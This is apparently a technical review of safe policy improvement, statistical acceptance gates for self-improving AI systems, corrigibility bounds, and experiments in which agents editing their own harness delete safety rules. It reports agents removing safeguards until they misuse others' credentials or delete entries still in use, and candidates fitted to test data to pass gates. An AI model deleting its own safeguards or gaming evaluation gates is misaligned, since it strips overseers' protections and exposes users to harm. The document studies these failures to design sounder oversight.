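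A safety limit is more useful when engineers understand what the number means. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, make it easier to interpret by assigning a cost of 1 when a safety requirement fails and ending the episode there. In their example, a cart balancing a pole has to tilt the pole to pass under a hanging obstacle without letting it fall. The total cost is then the probability of failure, with later failures counting for less. This discount can still make a limit look stricter than it is. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 counts for only 0.37, so a limit of 0.01 would permit such failures in 2.7 percent of episodes.

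### Keeping the old behaviour where data are thin

Often nobody can say where to set a safety limit, but people already tolerate the system in use. A natural requirement is that its replacement should not be noticeably worse. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives a method for this, SPIBB, which uses a fixed set of logs from the existing policy, called the *baseline*.

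The algorithm counts how often each action appears in the logs for each state. Where the count falls below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold. Suppose that when a parcel arrives damaged, the retailer's assistant pays a refund 50 percent of the time, sends a replacement 30 percent of the time and passes the case to staff 20 percent of the time. The logs hold thousands of refunds and replacements but only six cases passed to staff. With a threshold of 50, the new assistant still passes 20 percent of cases to staff. It handles the other 80 percent entirely with refunds or entirely with replacements, whichever has the higher estimated value.

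With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now an allowed error rate, the new policy's true performance is no more than ζ below the baseline's. The permitted loss is

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √((2/N) × log(2SA·2^S/δ)) − (estimated gain over the baseline)

Here V is the largest possible return, N is the threshold, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. If the estimated gain exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the update is a guaranteed improvement.

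The first term is usually enormous. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, rearrange the formula to find the threshold needed for a chosen ζ when the estimated gain is not yet known:

N = 32V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) × log(2SA·2^S/δ)

For a small grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, a largest return of 1, γ = 0.9, ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 205 million records of an action in a state before the new policy may change that action's probability there. Halving ζ would quadruple the figure. In practice, engineers choose a far smaller threshold by experiment, and the theorem then guarantees very little.

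Part of the excess arises because the proof assumes that any action could lead to any state. Wienhöft and colleagues replace each step that has many possible outcomes with a chain of steps that have two each, but only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same. The number of records needed for each action then grows with the logarithm of the number of states, rather than roughly in proportion to that number as in the older formula.

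Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser variant, which can lower the probability of an action with few records but not raise it. This variant has no safety guarantee, though in their experiments it was even safer than the original. They warn that this may not hold when data is collected over repeated rounds. If six unlucky cases lead the assistant to stop passing damaged parcels to staff, the next logs will contain no examples of it doing so, and there will be no evidence that stopping was a mistake. The original algorithm keeps trying the action at the old rate until there are enough records to judge it.

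### Moving and fixed baselines

The SPIBB theorem covers one update from one set of logs. The simplest way to repeat the update is to make each new policy the next baseline and collect new logs from it. At ζ = 0.02, each policy can then be 0.02 worse than the one before it, so twenty rounds permit a total loss of 0.4, which is 40 percent of the largest return in the grid example. The chance that at least one of the twenty guarantees fails also grows with each round, unless the engineers divide a fixed total failure probability among the rounds.

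A loss of 0.4 is a worst case. The algorithm picks policies that look better than the baseline, and many of them will be. Copying also protects rare situations, because if an action stays below the threshold in every round, each new policy copies its probability from the last. The twentieth assistant therefore treats that situation as the first did, and any losses must come from situations with enough records to permit a change.

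Keeping the original policy as the baseline in every round prevents the losses from adding up. Each new version is then at most 0.02 worse than the original, however many have come before it. But the theorem assumes that the baseline produced the logs, and after the first update a different assistant is answering the customers. Reusing the original logs would satisfy this assumption, but the same logs, baseline and threshold lead to the same policy, so the assistant would stop improving after one round.

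The retailer could instead keep the original assistant on a small share of conversations. Suppose the original handles 5 percent of 10,000 conversations a week. If one conversation in a hundred concerns a damaged parcel, it will see five such cases a week and pass one to staff. Reaching a threshold of 50 cases passed to staff would take about a year, and by then the products, the customers and the staff's own decisions may have changed. Meanwhile, 5 percent of customers would be using an assistant that the retailer believes is worse than the new one.

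If engineers run the algorithm on the current assistant's logs but keep the original assistant as the baseline, the theorem no longer applies and the improvements may be lost. Suppose the current assistant no longer sends replacements. The count for replacements then falls below the threshold, and the algorithm restores the original rate of 30 percent. When the data no longer cover what a fixed baseline does, the algorithm therefore moves the policy back towards that baseline.

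Sometimes the baseline is a group of people, and nobody can state the probabilities they follow. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from how often each action appears in the logs. This adds to the permitted loss

2R/(1 − γ) × √((3SA + 4·log(1/δ′))/(2n))

where R is the largest reward, n is the number of recorded episodes, and the allowed error rate rises by 2δ′. In the grid example, with R = 0.1, δ′ = 0.01 and 100,000 episodes, the addition is about 0.08, four times the original allowance. Bringing it down to 0.02 would take about 1.6 million episodes. A retailer replacing human agents would have to accept this loss only once, because every later baseline is software whose probabilities its engineers can read directly.

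### A certified region of parameters

Measuring against a fixed point takes data in every round. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids this by computing a safe region once, before any updates begin. The region is a set of parameter values around a policy that is safe on one task, and every policy in it is also safe on that task. Training on a new task can then use any algorithm that changes the parameters gradually, as long as it moves them back into the region after every step.

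The method needs a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. A program uses this rule to build the demonstration data, which lists every state that has at least one unsafe action and the safe actions there. The region is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. The researchers certify it by passing ranges of values through the neural network instead of single numbers. This gives a lower bound on the probability that any policy in the box assigns to safe actions.

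If a state has m safe actions, their total probability has to exceed m/(1 + m). With three safe actions, the total must exceed 0.75, so at least one of them has a probability above 0.25 and the unsafe actions together have less than 0.25. The most probable action is therefore safe, and an agent that always takes the most probable action never takes an unsafe one.

Every updated policy stays in the same fixed box, so the certificate covers the thousandth policy just as it covers the first. No loss accumulates across rounds, and no error probability has to be divided among them.

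The researchers tested this in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and the new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, the agent must collect good apples and leave poisoned ones, and the new task rearranges them. They compared their method with ordinary PPO training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old task. The table gives averages over ten runs.

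| Environment and method | Old task: share of critical states handled safely | Old task: share of safe episodes | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, ordinary PPO | 0.88 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, ordinary PPO | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

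In Frozen Lake, errors in 12 percent of the critical states made nine in ten episodes unsafe, because those states lay on the agent's path. In Poisoned Apple, the other methods also made errors, but only in states that their agents did not reach. SafeAdapt stayed safe there, but its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with ordinary PPO. On larger Frozen Lake maps, up to eight squares by eight, it stayed perfectly safe on the old task and did slightly worse on the new one.

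The guarantee depends on a complete list of critical states, which a program can produce for a grid but not for the retailer's conversations. Any state missing from the list is unprotected. The guarantee also depends on the agent always taking its most probable action, but language models usually draw their replies at random. In a state with three safe actions, an unsafe action could have a probability of nearly 0.25 and still satisfy the certificate. Over ten such states, the chance of at least one unsafe action could reach 94 percent.

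The experiments cover only one switch from an old task to a new one, and Anisimov and colleagues leave longer sequences to future work. Their theorem protects only the original task. To protect every task in a sequence, engineers would have to keep every earlier list and certify each new box against all of them. If they recentred the box on the latest policy and checked only the latest task, the baseline would again move with each round.

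### Corrigibility over many exchanges

Another kind of fixed requirement is that an AI system be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves bounds on how often a system of a particular design would fail to be corrigible.

The setting is a game between an assistant and a person with an off-switch. In each exchange, the assistant can act immediately, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the assistant off. The assistant receives five separate scores, which reward, in order of priority, waiting for approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure higher in the list.

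If the assistant learned the scores perfectly and planned perfectly, it would never act without approval, lie or take an irreversible step. With small errors, the probability of such a failure in a single exchange is at most a constant times the error. Over T exchanges, the bound is

(error) × (constant) × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

The bound is proportional to the error but grows geometrically with the number of exchanges. The assistant maximises a discounted total, in which a failure in exchange t counts only γᵗ times as much as one at the start. An assistant whose total is within a fixed tolerance of the best possible total can therefore fail more often in later exchanges.

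The proof also requires margins between the weights. Unless the designers clip the rewards, these margins are possible only when γ is below about one third. If γ is 0.3 and the bound for one exchange is 1 in 10,000, the bound rises to 1.8 percent over five exchanges and 65 percent over eight. At nine exchanges it exceeds 100 percent and no longer rules anything out.

The theorem also covers gradual loss of control, which Nayebi represents as a meter running from 0 to 1. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level λ within T exchanges is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.5 and T = 20, the bound is 99.4 percent, which is below 1, as the theorem states, but offers almost no reassurance.

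These bounds don't cover repeated training, because T counts exchanges between one finished assistant and its overseer. The closest case to a new version is an action that launches a sub-agent, but the proof assumes that the sub-agent inherits the five scores unchanged. A weekly update that retrains the truthfulness score breaks that assumption. Engineers would have to establish the error limits again for every version, measuring each retrained score against the behaviour it is meant to reward. If they compared it only with last week's score, the baseline would again shift with each update.

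Checking each new version directly also has limits. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. He shows that a check over a limited number of steps is feasible, and engineers could run one after every update. His check simulates many runs and adds random noise to protect private data. It passes the agent if the estimated failure rate is below one quarter, so an agent that misbehaved in 10 percent of runs would usually pass.

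## Statistical tests for accepting each new version

Engineers can also leave the training algorithm unrestricted and add an *acceptance gate*, a test that each candidate must pass before it replaces the current version. A gate works with any source of candidates, including update methods that no theorem covers. Because the test relies on samples, it will occasionally pass a bad candidate, and the chance that this happens at least once grows with each weekly update.

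### Testing a candidate on old data

The high-confidence policy improvement method of Thomas and colleagues tests a candidate on logs from the policy in use, before any customer meets it. It gives more weight to the logged conversations that the candidate would have been more likely to produce. Suppose the retailer's assistant refunds half of all damaged parcels and the candidate would refund 80 percent. A logged conversation with a refund then counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times, and one without a refund counts 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. If a conversation contains several decisions, the ratios multiply:

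estimate = (total reward in the conversation) × Π (candidate's probability of the action)/(old policy's probability of the action)

The average of these estimates is correct in expectation if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. If it had no chance of taking some of them, and rewards are never negative, the estimate tends to be too low, which is an error on the safe side.

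The average can also be very noisy. With ten such decisions in each conversation, about one logged conversation in a thousand would contain ten refunds, and that conversation would count 110 times in the average. Thomas and colleagues therefore compute a lower confidence bound, a figure that exceeds the true performance with probability at most δ. They replace the old policy with the candidate only if this bound reaches the chosen floor. This method accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole, whereas SPIBB copies the old policy only where data are scarce.

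Three methods of computing the bound differ in how cautious they are and how much data they need. A concentration inequality relies on no false assumptions but is very cautious. In 100,000 simulated trials with an allowed error rate of 5 percent, it made no errors. Student's t-test and a bootstrap that resamples the data need fewer records, but their error rates can exceed the allowed rate, δ. In a simulation of a weak car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, a test using the concentration inequality could accept an improved policy after 900 recorded attempts. Restricting the search to mixtures with the original policy reduced this to 400.

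The method uses a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it once. If engineers tested two candidates on the same data and deployed one that passed, the chance of error could be as high as 2δ.

An incremental version, Daedalus, repeats the process. It collects new data with the approved policy with the best predicted performance, then chooses and tests another candidate. It discards the test data after each acceptance. In the experiments the floor stayed at the original policy's estimated performance, so the guarantee allowed the twentieth policy to be worse than the nineteenth but not worse than the original. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, also allow the previous policy's performance as the floor. They point out that reweighting is least noisy for candidates that resemble the deployed policy, so those candidates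 pass more easily. They therefore deploy several different approved policies at once, so that the logs can support a wider range of candidates.

All of this assumes that future customers resemble those in the logs. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) that trends and seasons often violate this assumption in marketing. A bound the retailer computed from November's logs may not hold for January's returns.

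### An error budget for the whole run

Daedalus applies the error rate δ separately at every iteration, so the risk grows with each round. At 5 percent a round, fifty independent tests of candidates that are no better than the current version accept at least one with probability of about 92 percent. The limit that also covers dependent tests, the sum of the individual chances, is called the *union bound*. Those chances need not be equal, so engineers can fix a total α and give test number k the level

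α_k = 6α/(π²k²)

If the kth test uses level 6α/(π²k²), the levels never add up to more than α, however many tests there are, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. With α = 0.05, the level is 0.030 for the first test, 0.0003 for the tenth and 0.000012 for the fiftieth. Tests that reject a candidate count too, because each could have accepted a bad one.

The fiftieth test is about 4,000 times stricter than a 5 percent test, but it does not need 4,000 times the data. The evidence required grows with the logarithm of 1/α_k, which is 11.3 for the fiftieth test and 3.0 for a 5 percent test, a ratio of just under four. Suppose engineers score both versions on the same conversations, and each difference in score lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, then certifies an observed average gain g if the number of comparisons exceeds

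2·log(1/α_k)/g²

For a gain of 0.1, the test needs about 600 comparisons at a level of 0.05 and about 2,260 by the fiftieth test. If the engineers knew in advance that they would run fifty tests, they could run each at a level of 0.001, with about 1,380 comparisons.

### Tests that can stop at any time

A conventional test fixes the sample size in advance. If engineers check the result after every hundred conversations and stop as soon as it looks good, the chance of a false success rises above the test's stated level. Sengupta (2026) points out in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that a system that inspects its own statistics every round always has this problem.

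An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often anyone looks at it. To build one, engineers start with a value of 1 and have the old and new versions answer the same customer messages. They multiply the value by 1.5 each time the new version wins and by 0.5 each time it loses, ignoring ties. If the new version is no better, it has at most a ½ chance of winning each comparison that isn't a tie, so the average multiplier is at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1. The expected value therefore never rises above 1, even if the engineers choose when to stop. If they stop when the value reaches 20, the chance of ever reaching it is at most 1/20, because a higher chance would push the expected value above 1. In general, by *Ville's inequality*, accepting a candidate when the value reaches 1/α keeps the probability of accepting one that is no better at or below α.

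At the 5 percent level, eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6 and the threshold is 20. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins. At the level used for the fiftieth test above, the value has to reach about 82,000, which takes 28 wins in a row.

The multipliers affect which improvements the test can detect. With 1.5 and 0.5, a candidate has to win more than 63 percent of non-tied comparisons for the value to grow in the long run. A candidate that wins 60 percent is a real improvement, but its value shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, so it can pass only through a lucky streak. Multipliers closer to 1 can detect smaller gains but take longer to detect large ones.

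### Reusing the test data

An error budget works only if each test is valid for its candidate, and a test may not be valid if the candidate's designer has seen the test data. Suppose the retailer tests every version on the same forty conversations and shows a language model the ones that the current assistant handled badly. The model writes special instructions for eight of them. The new assistant wins those eight comparisons and ties the other thirty-two, so the e-process reaches 25.6 and the candidate passes at the 5 percent level, even though it may be no better for any other customer. The guarantee from Ville's inequality still holds when engineers choose when to stop testing, but not when the candidate has been fitted to the test data.

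Thomas and colleagues examined a milder case in Daedalus2, a variant of their algorithm that keeps its old test data after accepting a policy. Earlier test results then affect which policy collects the next data, and therefore which candidate the algorithm chooses, so their proof no longer applies after the first change of policy. They recommended the variant anyway because they expected the benefit of a growing test set to outweigh the small bias. In their experiments, it wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6 percent of the time, when up to 5 percent was allowed. But the test results influenced the next candidate only very indirectly, whereas a language model that reads the failed test cases gets much more information about the test data.

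How much a designer can exploit the test also depends on how many different systems the designer can produce. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that guarantees that hold for any data distribution survive self-modification only if the family of models the system can become has bounded capacity, meaning a limited ability to fit arbitrary data.

The simplest remedy is fresh data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which studies changes to the software around a language model, requires new reference data after each adopted change. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, objects that a self-improving agent rarely has a steady supply of new labelled examples.

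Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout* in 2015 so that one test set could be used more times. A program compares each candidate's score on the training data with its score on the test data. If the two are close, the program reports only the training score, which reveals very little about the test data. If they differ, it reports the test score with random noise added. It can do this only a limited number of times before the engineers need a new test set.

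Another option is to keep a large pool of test cases and draw a new random sample from it once each candidate is final. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows that each test then remains valid even if earlier results influenced the candidate and some cases appear more than once. But the conclusion applies only to the average score on that pool. An assistant with special instructions for eight of forty conversations is better on average across those forty, so a valid test could correctly accept it without showing whether it is better for the retailer's new customers.

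### A bound for the run or for each decision

Wu and colleagues introduced the Statistical Gödel Machine in October 2025. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected success. Nobody can produce such proofs for ordinary machine learning, so Wu and colleagues use a statistical test instead. The test keeps the probability of *ever* accepting an update that does not improve on the current version at or below a chosen δ.

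The bound requires that the engineers fix the candidate, the current version and the error level before they draw the test sample, that each test be valid given everything that happened before it, and that the error levels add up to no more than δ. Each test must also use only its own evidence. The formulas in the original version multiply the e-process from one candidate to the next, so strong evidence for one good update could help a later bad one to pass. In the simulations of a 2026 revision, the e-process restarts at 1 for each test.

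When these conditions hold and the measure of success stays the same, every accepted version is better than the one before it with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee covers only the measured score, so a system can still lose a safeguard that the score doesn't measure. A gate that accepts versions worse than the current one by up to some tolerance has no such guarantee, and neither does SPIBB with a moving baseline.

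PACE, which appeared in June 2026, uses the e-process described above, with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5. It limits the chance of accepting each non-improving candidate to α but does not divide a total error budget among candidates. ZayxShawn states that this gives no bound for the whole run. With α at 5 percent, fifty non-improving candidates could produce 2.5 false acceptances on average.

ZayxShawn gives two reasons for rejecting stricter correction. The first is that dividing an error budget requires knowing the number of tests in advance, which is true of an equal division but not of a schedule such as 6α/(π²k²). The second, more serious reason is that strict correction can reject real improvements. ZayxShawn tested a gate that controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted updates that are false. At a level of 0.01, the gate missed the one real improvement in the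 experiment, and with only twenty test questions it recovered about 70 percent of the gain. This is evidence that one stricter method lost useful updates, but unlike the Statistical Gödel Machine, that method did not control the chance of making any error over the run.

### What the experiments found

ZayxShawn's experiments used small Qwen2.5 language models to solve school mathematics problems while another model proposed changes to their instructions. The usual "greedy" rule accepts any change that raises the score on a small test set, here the same forty questions every round. A separate set of 120 questions measured the true effect of the changes.

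In one experiment, the initial instructions contained a harmful sentence, and removing it was a large, known improvement. The greedy rule made about three changes per run, and 30 to 42 percent of them did not help. In all five runs, PACE accepted only the real improvement. With the largest model, accuracy rose by 74 percentage points on average under PACE and by 54 under the greedy rule, whose results varied widely between runs. With the middle-sized model, accuracy rose by the same amount under both. When ZayxShawn made the harmful sentence milder, PACE kept 14 of the 18 available points.

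In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. The greedy rule made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72 to 100 percent did not help, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made fewer than one change per run and kept accuracy within about a point of its starting level. A conventional paired test with a fixed sample size did about as well in both experiments, so most of the benefit came from using a statistical test rather than from being able to stop early. These results come from three to five runs per setting with one family of models and don't show how often PACE would err over hundreds of rounds.

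Wu and colleagues first tested their gate on changes to the settings used in training image classifiers. On the ImageNet-100 dataset, the gate rejected a change that seemed to add 2.9 points of accuracy in short trials but lost 4.0 points in longer ones. The acceptances they reported are less convincing. On CIFAR-100, the gate accepted a gain of 5.5 points measured over 30 pairs of training runs. But a difference between two accuracies can range from −100 to 100 points. With that range and an error rate of 10 percent, Hoeffding's inequality puts the lower bound about 39 points below the measured average, so the bound is far below zero. The revision makes a similar correction for the CIFAR-10 dataset and no longer counts that result as a certified improvement.

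The revision also compares the two kinds of error control in a simulation of 2,000 runs, each with forty rounds. In every round, a random candidate, which might be better, equal or worse, had to pass a short screen and then a test of up to 512 comparisons. One gate used a 5 percent level for every test, while the other divided a total of 5 percent across the tests, giving test k a level of 0.05/(k(k + 1)).

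| | 5 percent for every test | 5 percent for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that accepted a non-improving update | 3.95% | 0.15% |
| Real improvements accepted per run, largest gain 0.25 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Real improvements accepted per run, largest gain 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The 5 percent gate made far fewer errors than the 92 percent calculation might suggest, because many candidates were real improvements, the screen removed many of the others, and the test was conservative. Nearly all the updates it wrongly accepted were ineffective rather than harmful. The gate with a total budget lost few real improvements when gains were large but three quarters of them when gains were small. This supports ZayxShawn's concern about power, though only for small gains and tests of limited size.

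The loss comes from the later tests, which have stricter levels but no more data. Wu and colleagues calculated the probability that a candidate with a true gain of 0.10 would pass the full test, and compared it with the highest probability that any test with the same level and number of comparisons could achieve.

| Test | Error level | Chance of passing | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
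| No budget | 0.05 | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st | 0.025 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.00003 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would help, but by the fortieth round it could not raise a good candidate's chance of passing above 4 percent. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in this setting, a gate with a fixed limit on the data for each test will accept only finitely many updates, even if the candidates keep improving. Limited data can make a good candidate at most a fixed number of times more likely to pass than a useless one. Since the useless candidates' chances have a finite sum over all rounds, the good candidates' chances do too. Larger samples in later rounds avoid this for gains of a fixed size, and the logarithm keeps the increase modest. Shrinking gains require more data, because halving the gain quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

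Engineers can save part of the error budget by first screening each candidate with a quick test on separate data. Only candidates that pass go on to the full test, and only full tests use up the budget. If one candidate in five passes the screen, the fiftieth candidate would be roughly the tenth to take the full test. Under the schedule 6α/(π²k²) with α = 0.05, its error level is then 0.0003 instead of 0.000012.

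### The cost of checking

A gate can also be so strict that the system stops learning. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, tested this in a simple simulated pushing task with 2,000 trial episodes at each stage. A gate based only on the possible range of scores accepted none of the proposed updates. A gate that compared the current and proposed versions on fresh paired trials accepted 31.6 percent. Yet when each method controlled its own training, a system that accepted every update and kept practising on old data learned better than the gated ones. Testing uses up trials that the system could otherwise learn from, and in this task the protection was not worth the lost training.

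Sengupta's system for coding agents includes a gate built on the Statistical Gödel Machine, but he left the gate out of the runs on real software problems because it took too long.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, reuse earlier scores to reduce the testing needed while keeping the bound for the whole run. In their experiments, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote its own instructions over eight rounds, with eight candidates in each. A candidate had to gain at least two percentage points on 1,500 mathematics tasks and lose no more than two on 1,500 general-knowledge tasks. Their gate uses earlier scores to predict how each candidate will do, fixes the predictions, and then draws a random order for the tasks. A poor prediction makes the test slower but does not affect its validity. With the schedule 6α/(π²k²) and a total α of 5 percent, the gate made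 no wrong decision in 384 replays of recorded rounds and needed 19.4 percent of the scores on average.

They also ran complete training loops with equal evaluation budgets. Over three runs, their gate accepted three updates, all of which met the requirements, and accuracy on new mathematics problems rose by 11.2 points. Scoring every candidate on every task used up the budget after four rounds and raised accuracy by 5.3 points. A gate that compared versions on three mathematics tasks and a small set of control tasks accepted 22 updates, 18 of which failed the requirements, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Strict control over the whole run did not prevent learning here, because their gate used less of the budget on each test, which left enough for more rounds.

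The bound covers only the requirements that Wang and colleagues set, one of which compares each candidate with its immediate predecessor. Each accepted version may lose up to two points of general knowledge, so five correct acceptances could add up to a loss of ten points. In the recorded runs, however, general knowledge rose by 0.4 points on average.

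## Self-improving agents that delete redundant safety rules

An agent that edits its own safety rules can lose its protection against harm even if the gate evaluates every update correctly. Safety rules often overlap, so the agent can delete one without behaving any differently in tests, and the loss matters only when another rule later fails.

Many self-improving agents keep the same language model and rewrite its *harness*, meaning the instructions, notes, tool rules and other software around it. Changing the harness changes the policy. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a typical loop. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and a program groups the failures by cause. The same model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. The next harness includes each edit that raises the success rate on at least one of two sets of tasks and lowers it on neither.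 Success rates rose for all three models on all three benchmarks. On the second set of command-line tasks, for example, GLM-5 went from 42.9 to 57.1 percent, although this may overstate the gain on fresh tasks because the loop also used that set to choose edits.

### Masked deletions and margin

Suppose the retailer's harness requires the assistant to confirm that a person asking for a refund placed the order, and to send refunds only to the card used for the purchase. Either rule stops an impostor from collecting someone else's money. If the agent deletes one, the other still blocks every impostor in the tests, so *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) calls such a deletion *masked*.

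The harness loses *margin*, the smallest number of further deletions that would push the rate of harm above a set limit, here 5 percent. If two rules are each enough to keep harm within the limit, the margin is 2, and a masked deletion of one reduces it to 1. Tests of the agent's current behaviour can't distinguish the two cases. To measure the margin, engineers have to remove rules on purpose and test what is left.

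Checking for harm in each round helps little, because a masked deletion leaves the harness's rate of harm within the limit. If the gate checks k tasks that contain a trap, its chance of detecting any new harm is at most 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or 19 percent for four tasks. In So and colleagues' main experiment, masked deletions caused new harm in only 1.6 percent of trap tasks, so a four-task check would detect about 6 percent of these deletions.

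The same problem can arise between different parts of a harness. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) identifies 43 pairs of updates that were safe separately but unsafe together, and 18 sets of three whose danger did not come from any pair within them. A loop that tests edits one at a time before merging them can miss such combinations, and the number of combinations to test grows very quickly with the number of edits.

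### The experiments

So and colleagues used two simulated environments, each with four written safeguards. In AppWorld, an agent uses apps on a person's behalf, and its notes contain login details. In the trap tasks, one note holds another user's working credential, which the task never requires. The safeguards label each note with its owner, require any credential taken from the notes to match the requester's own, require the agent to check the account after login, and forbid using anyone else's credentials. In OpsSim, an agent clears out old entries on a computer service, and the traps tempt it to delete entries still in use. One safeguard requires the agent to ask the owner before deleting anything.

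An experiment measured harm under all 16 subsets of four safeguards. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent in AppWorld, credential misuse fell from 69 percent of trap tasks with no safeguards to zero with all four. Either the owner label or the matching rule alone kept misuse below 1 percent. With both removed, the other two safeguards left it at 5.8 percent, just over the limit. The full set therefore had a margin of 2, the smallest number of deletions that pushed misuse over the limit.

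They then ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of these, called *stress loops*, each round tested a proposal to delete one randomly chosen safeguard. The gate compared the old and new harnesses, usually on 40 tasks, about four of which contained traps. Most loops ran for eight rounds. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the text freely.

### Deletions that pass by chance

In AppWorld the safeguards had little effect on task success, so chance largely decided which harness scored higher. A greedy gate, which accepts any higher score, accepted 48 percent of the proposed deletions, and a gate modelled on the *Self-Harness* rule accepted 44 percent. A paired significance test, which counts only the tasks that exactly one of the two harnesses solves, accepted 4 percent.

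Five of the six greedy loops ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguards left, while none of the six paired loops did. Losing the safeguards did not improve performance on ordinary tasks. The final greedy harnesses solved 36 percent of new ones, and the original solved 40 percent. The tests also showed no sign of the coming loss of protection. Under these three gates, across the 114 trap tasks used to test accepted deletions that left the harness protected, the new harness never caused harm that the old one had avoided.

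The paired gate applies its 5 percent error level in every round, so its protection weakens over time. The chance of an unprotected harness rises from 0.3 percent after eight rounds to 19 percent after 64 and 77 percent after 200, according to projections by So and colleagues. An error budget for the whole run removes most of this risk, but with 40-task batches it also blocks useful changes. By round 64, an edit that truly raised success by 27.5 percentage points would pass only 4 percent of the time.

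### Deletions that improve performance

A significance test offers much less protection when a safeguard really does get in the way of the task. Let g be the average gain in success from deleting it, σ the standard deviation of the difference in success on a single task, and n the number of tasks in the batch. The standardised gain is

z = g√n/σ

and the approximate chances of acceptance are

greedy gate: Φ(z)

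paired gate: Φ(z − z_α)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z_α is 1.645 for a test at the 5 percent level. If there is no real gain, z is zero, so the greedy gate accepts about half the time (less in practice, because it rejects ties) and the paired gate accepts 5 percent of the time.

Suppose the retailer's assistant has to ask a manager before paying certain refunds, and deleting this rule raises the share of cases it settles by 10 percentage points. If σ is 0.4, the paired gate accepts the deletion about 30 percent of the time with a batch of 20 tasks, 47 percent with 40 and 86 percent with 120. Engineers normally enlarge the batch to avoid mistakes, but here a larger batch makes the gate more likely to remove the safety rule, because the gate detects the gain in settled cases more reliably.

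So and colleagues tested this in OpsSim by having the owner fail to reply on some tasks, so that the rule about asking the owner lowered the agent's success rate. When the safeguards reduced success by 15 percentage points, paired loops with 20-task batches kept all six harnesses protected, while those with 40-task batches lost protection in all six. When the reduction was only 3 or 8 points, five of six loops with 120-task batches still ended unprotected at each level. With 40-task batches, none did at 3 points and one did at 8. However, the 120-task batches drew repeatedly from only 60 tasks, and counting each task once would have reversed four of their ten acceptances. It is therefore more certain that larger batches make loss of protection more likely than exactly how large a reduction in success leads to it.

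Across all the stress loops, the paired gate accepted 3 percent of deletions with z below 1.645 and 50 percent of those with z above it. An error budget does little to stop the deletions above 1.645, because they really do improve the measured score.

### Harm checks and a change of model

Some of the gates also use the results of the trap tasks. The *veto* gate rejects a higher-scoring harness if, in the batch, it causes harm that its predecessor avoided. The *audit veto* does the same with 120 extra runs on trap tasks. The *margin-aware* gate removes each safeguard from the proposed harness in turn and requires every reduced version to stay within the harm limit. The table gives results for six AppWorld loops per gate.

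| Gate | Loops that became unprotected | Average final margin | Credential misuse after switching to Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Veto | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Audit veto | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Margin-aware | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

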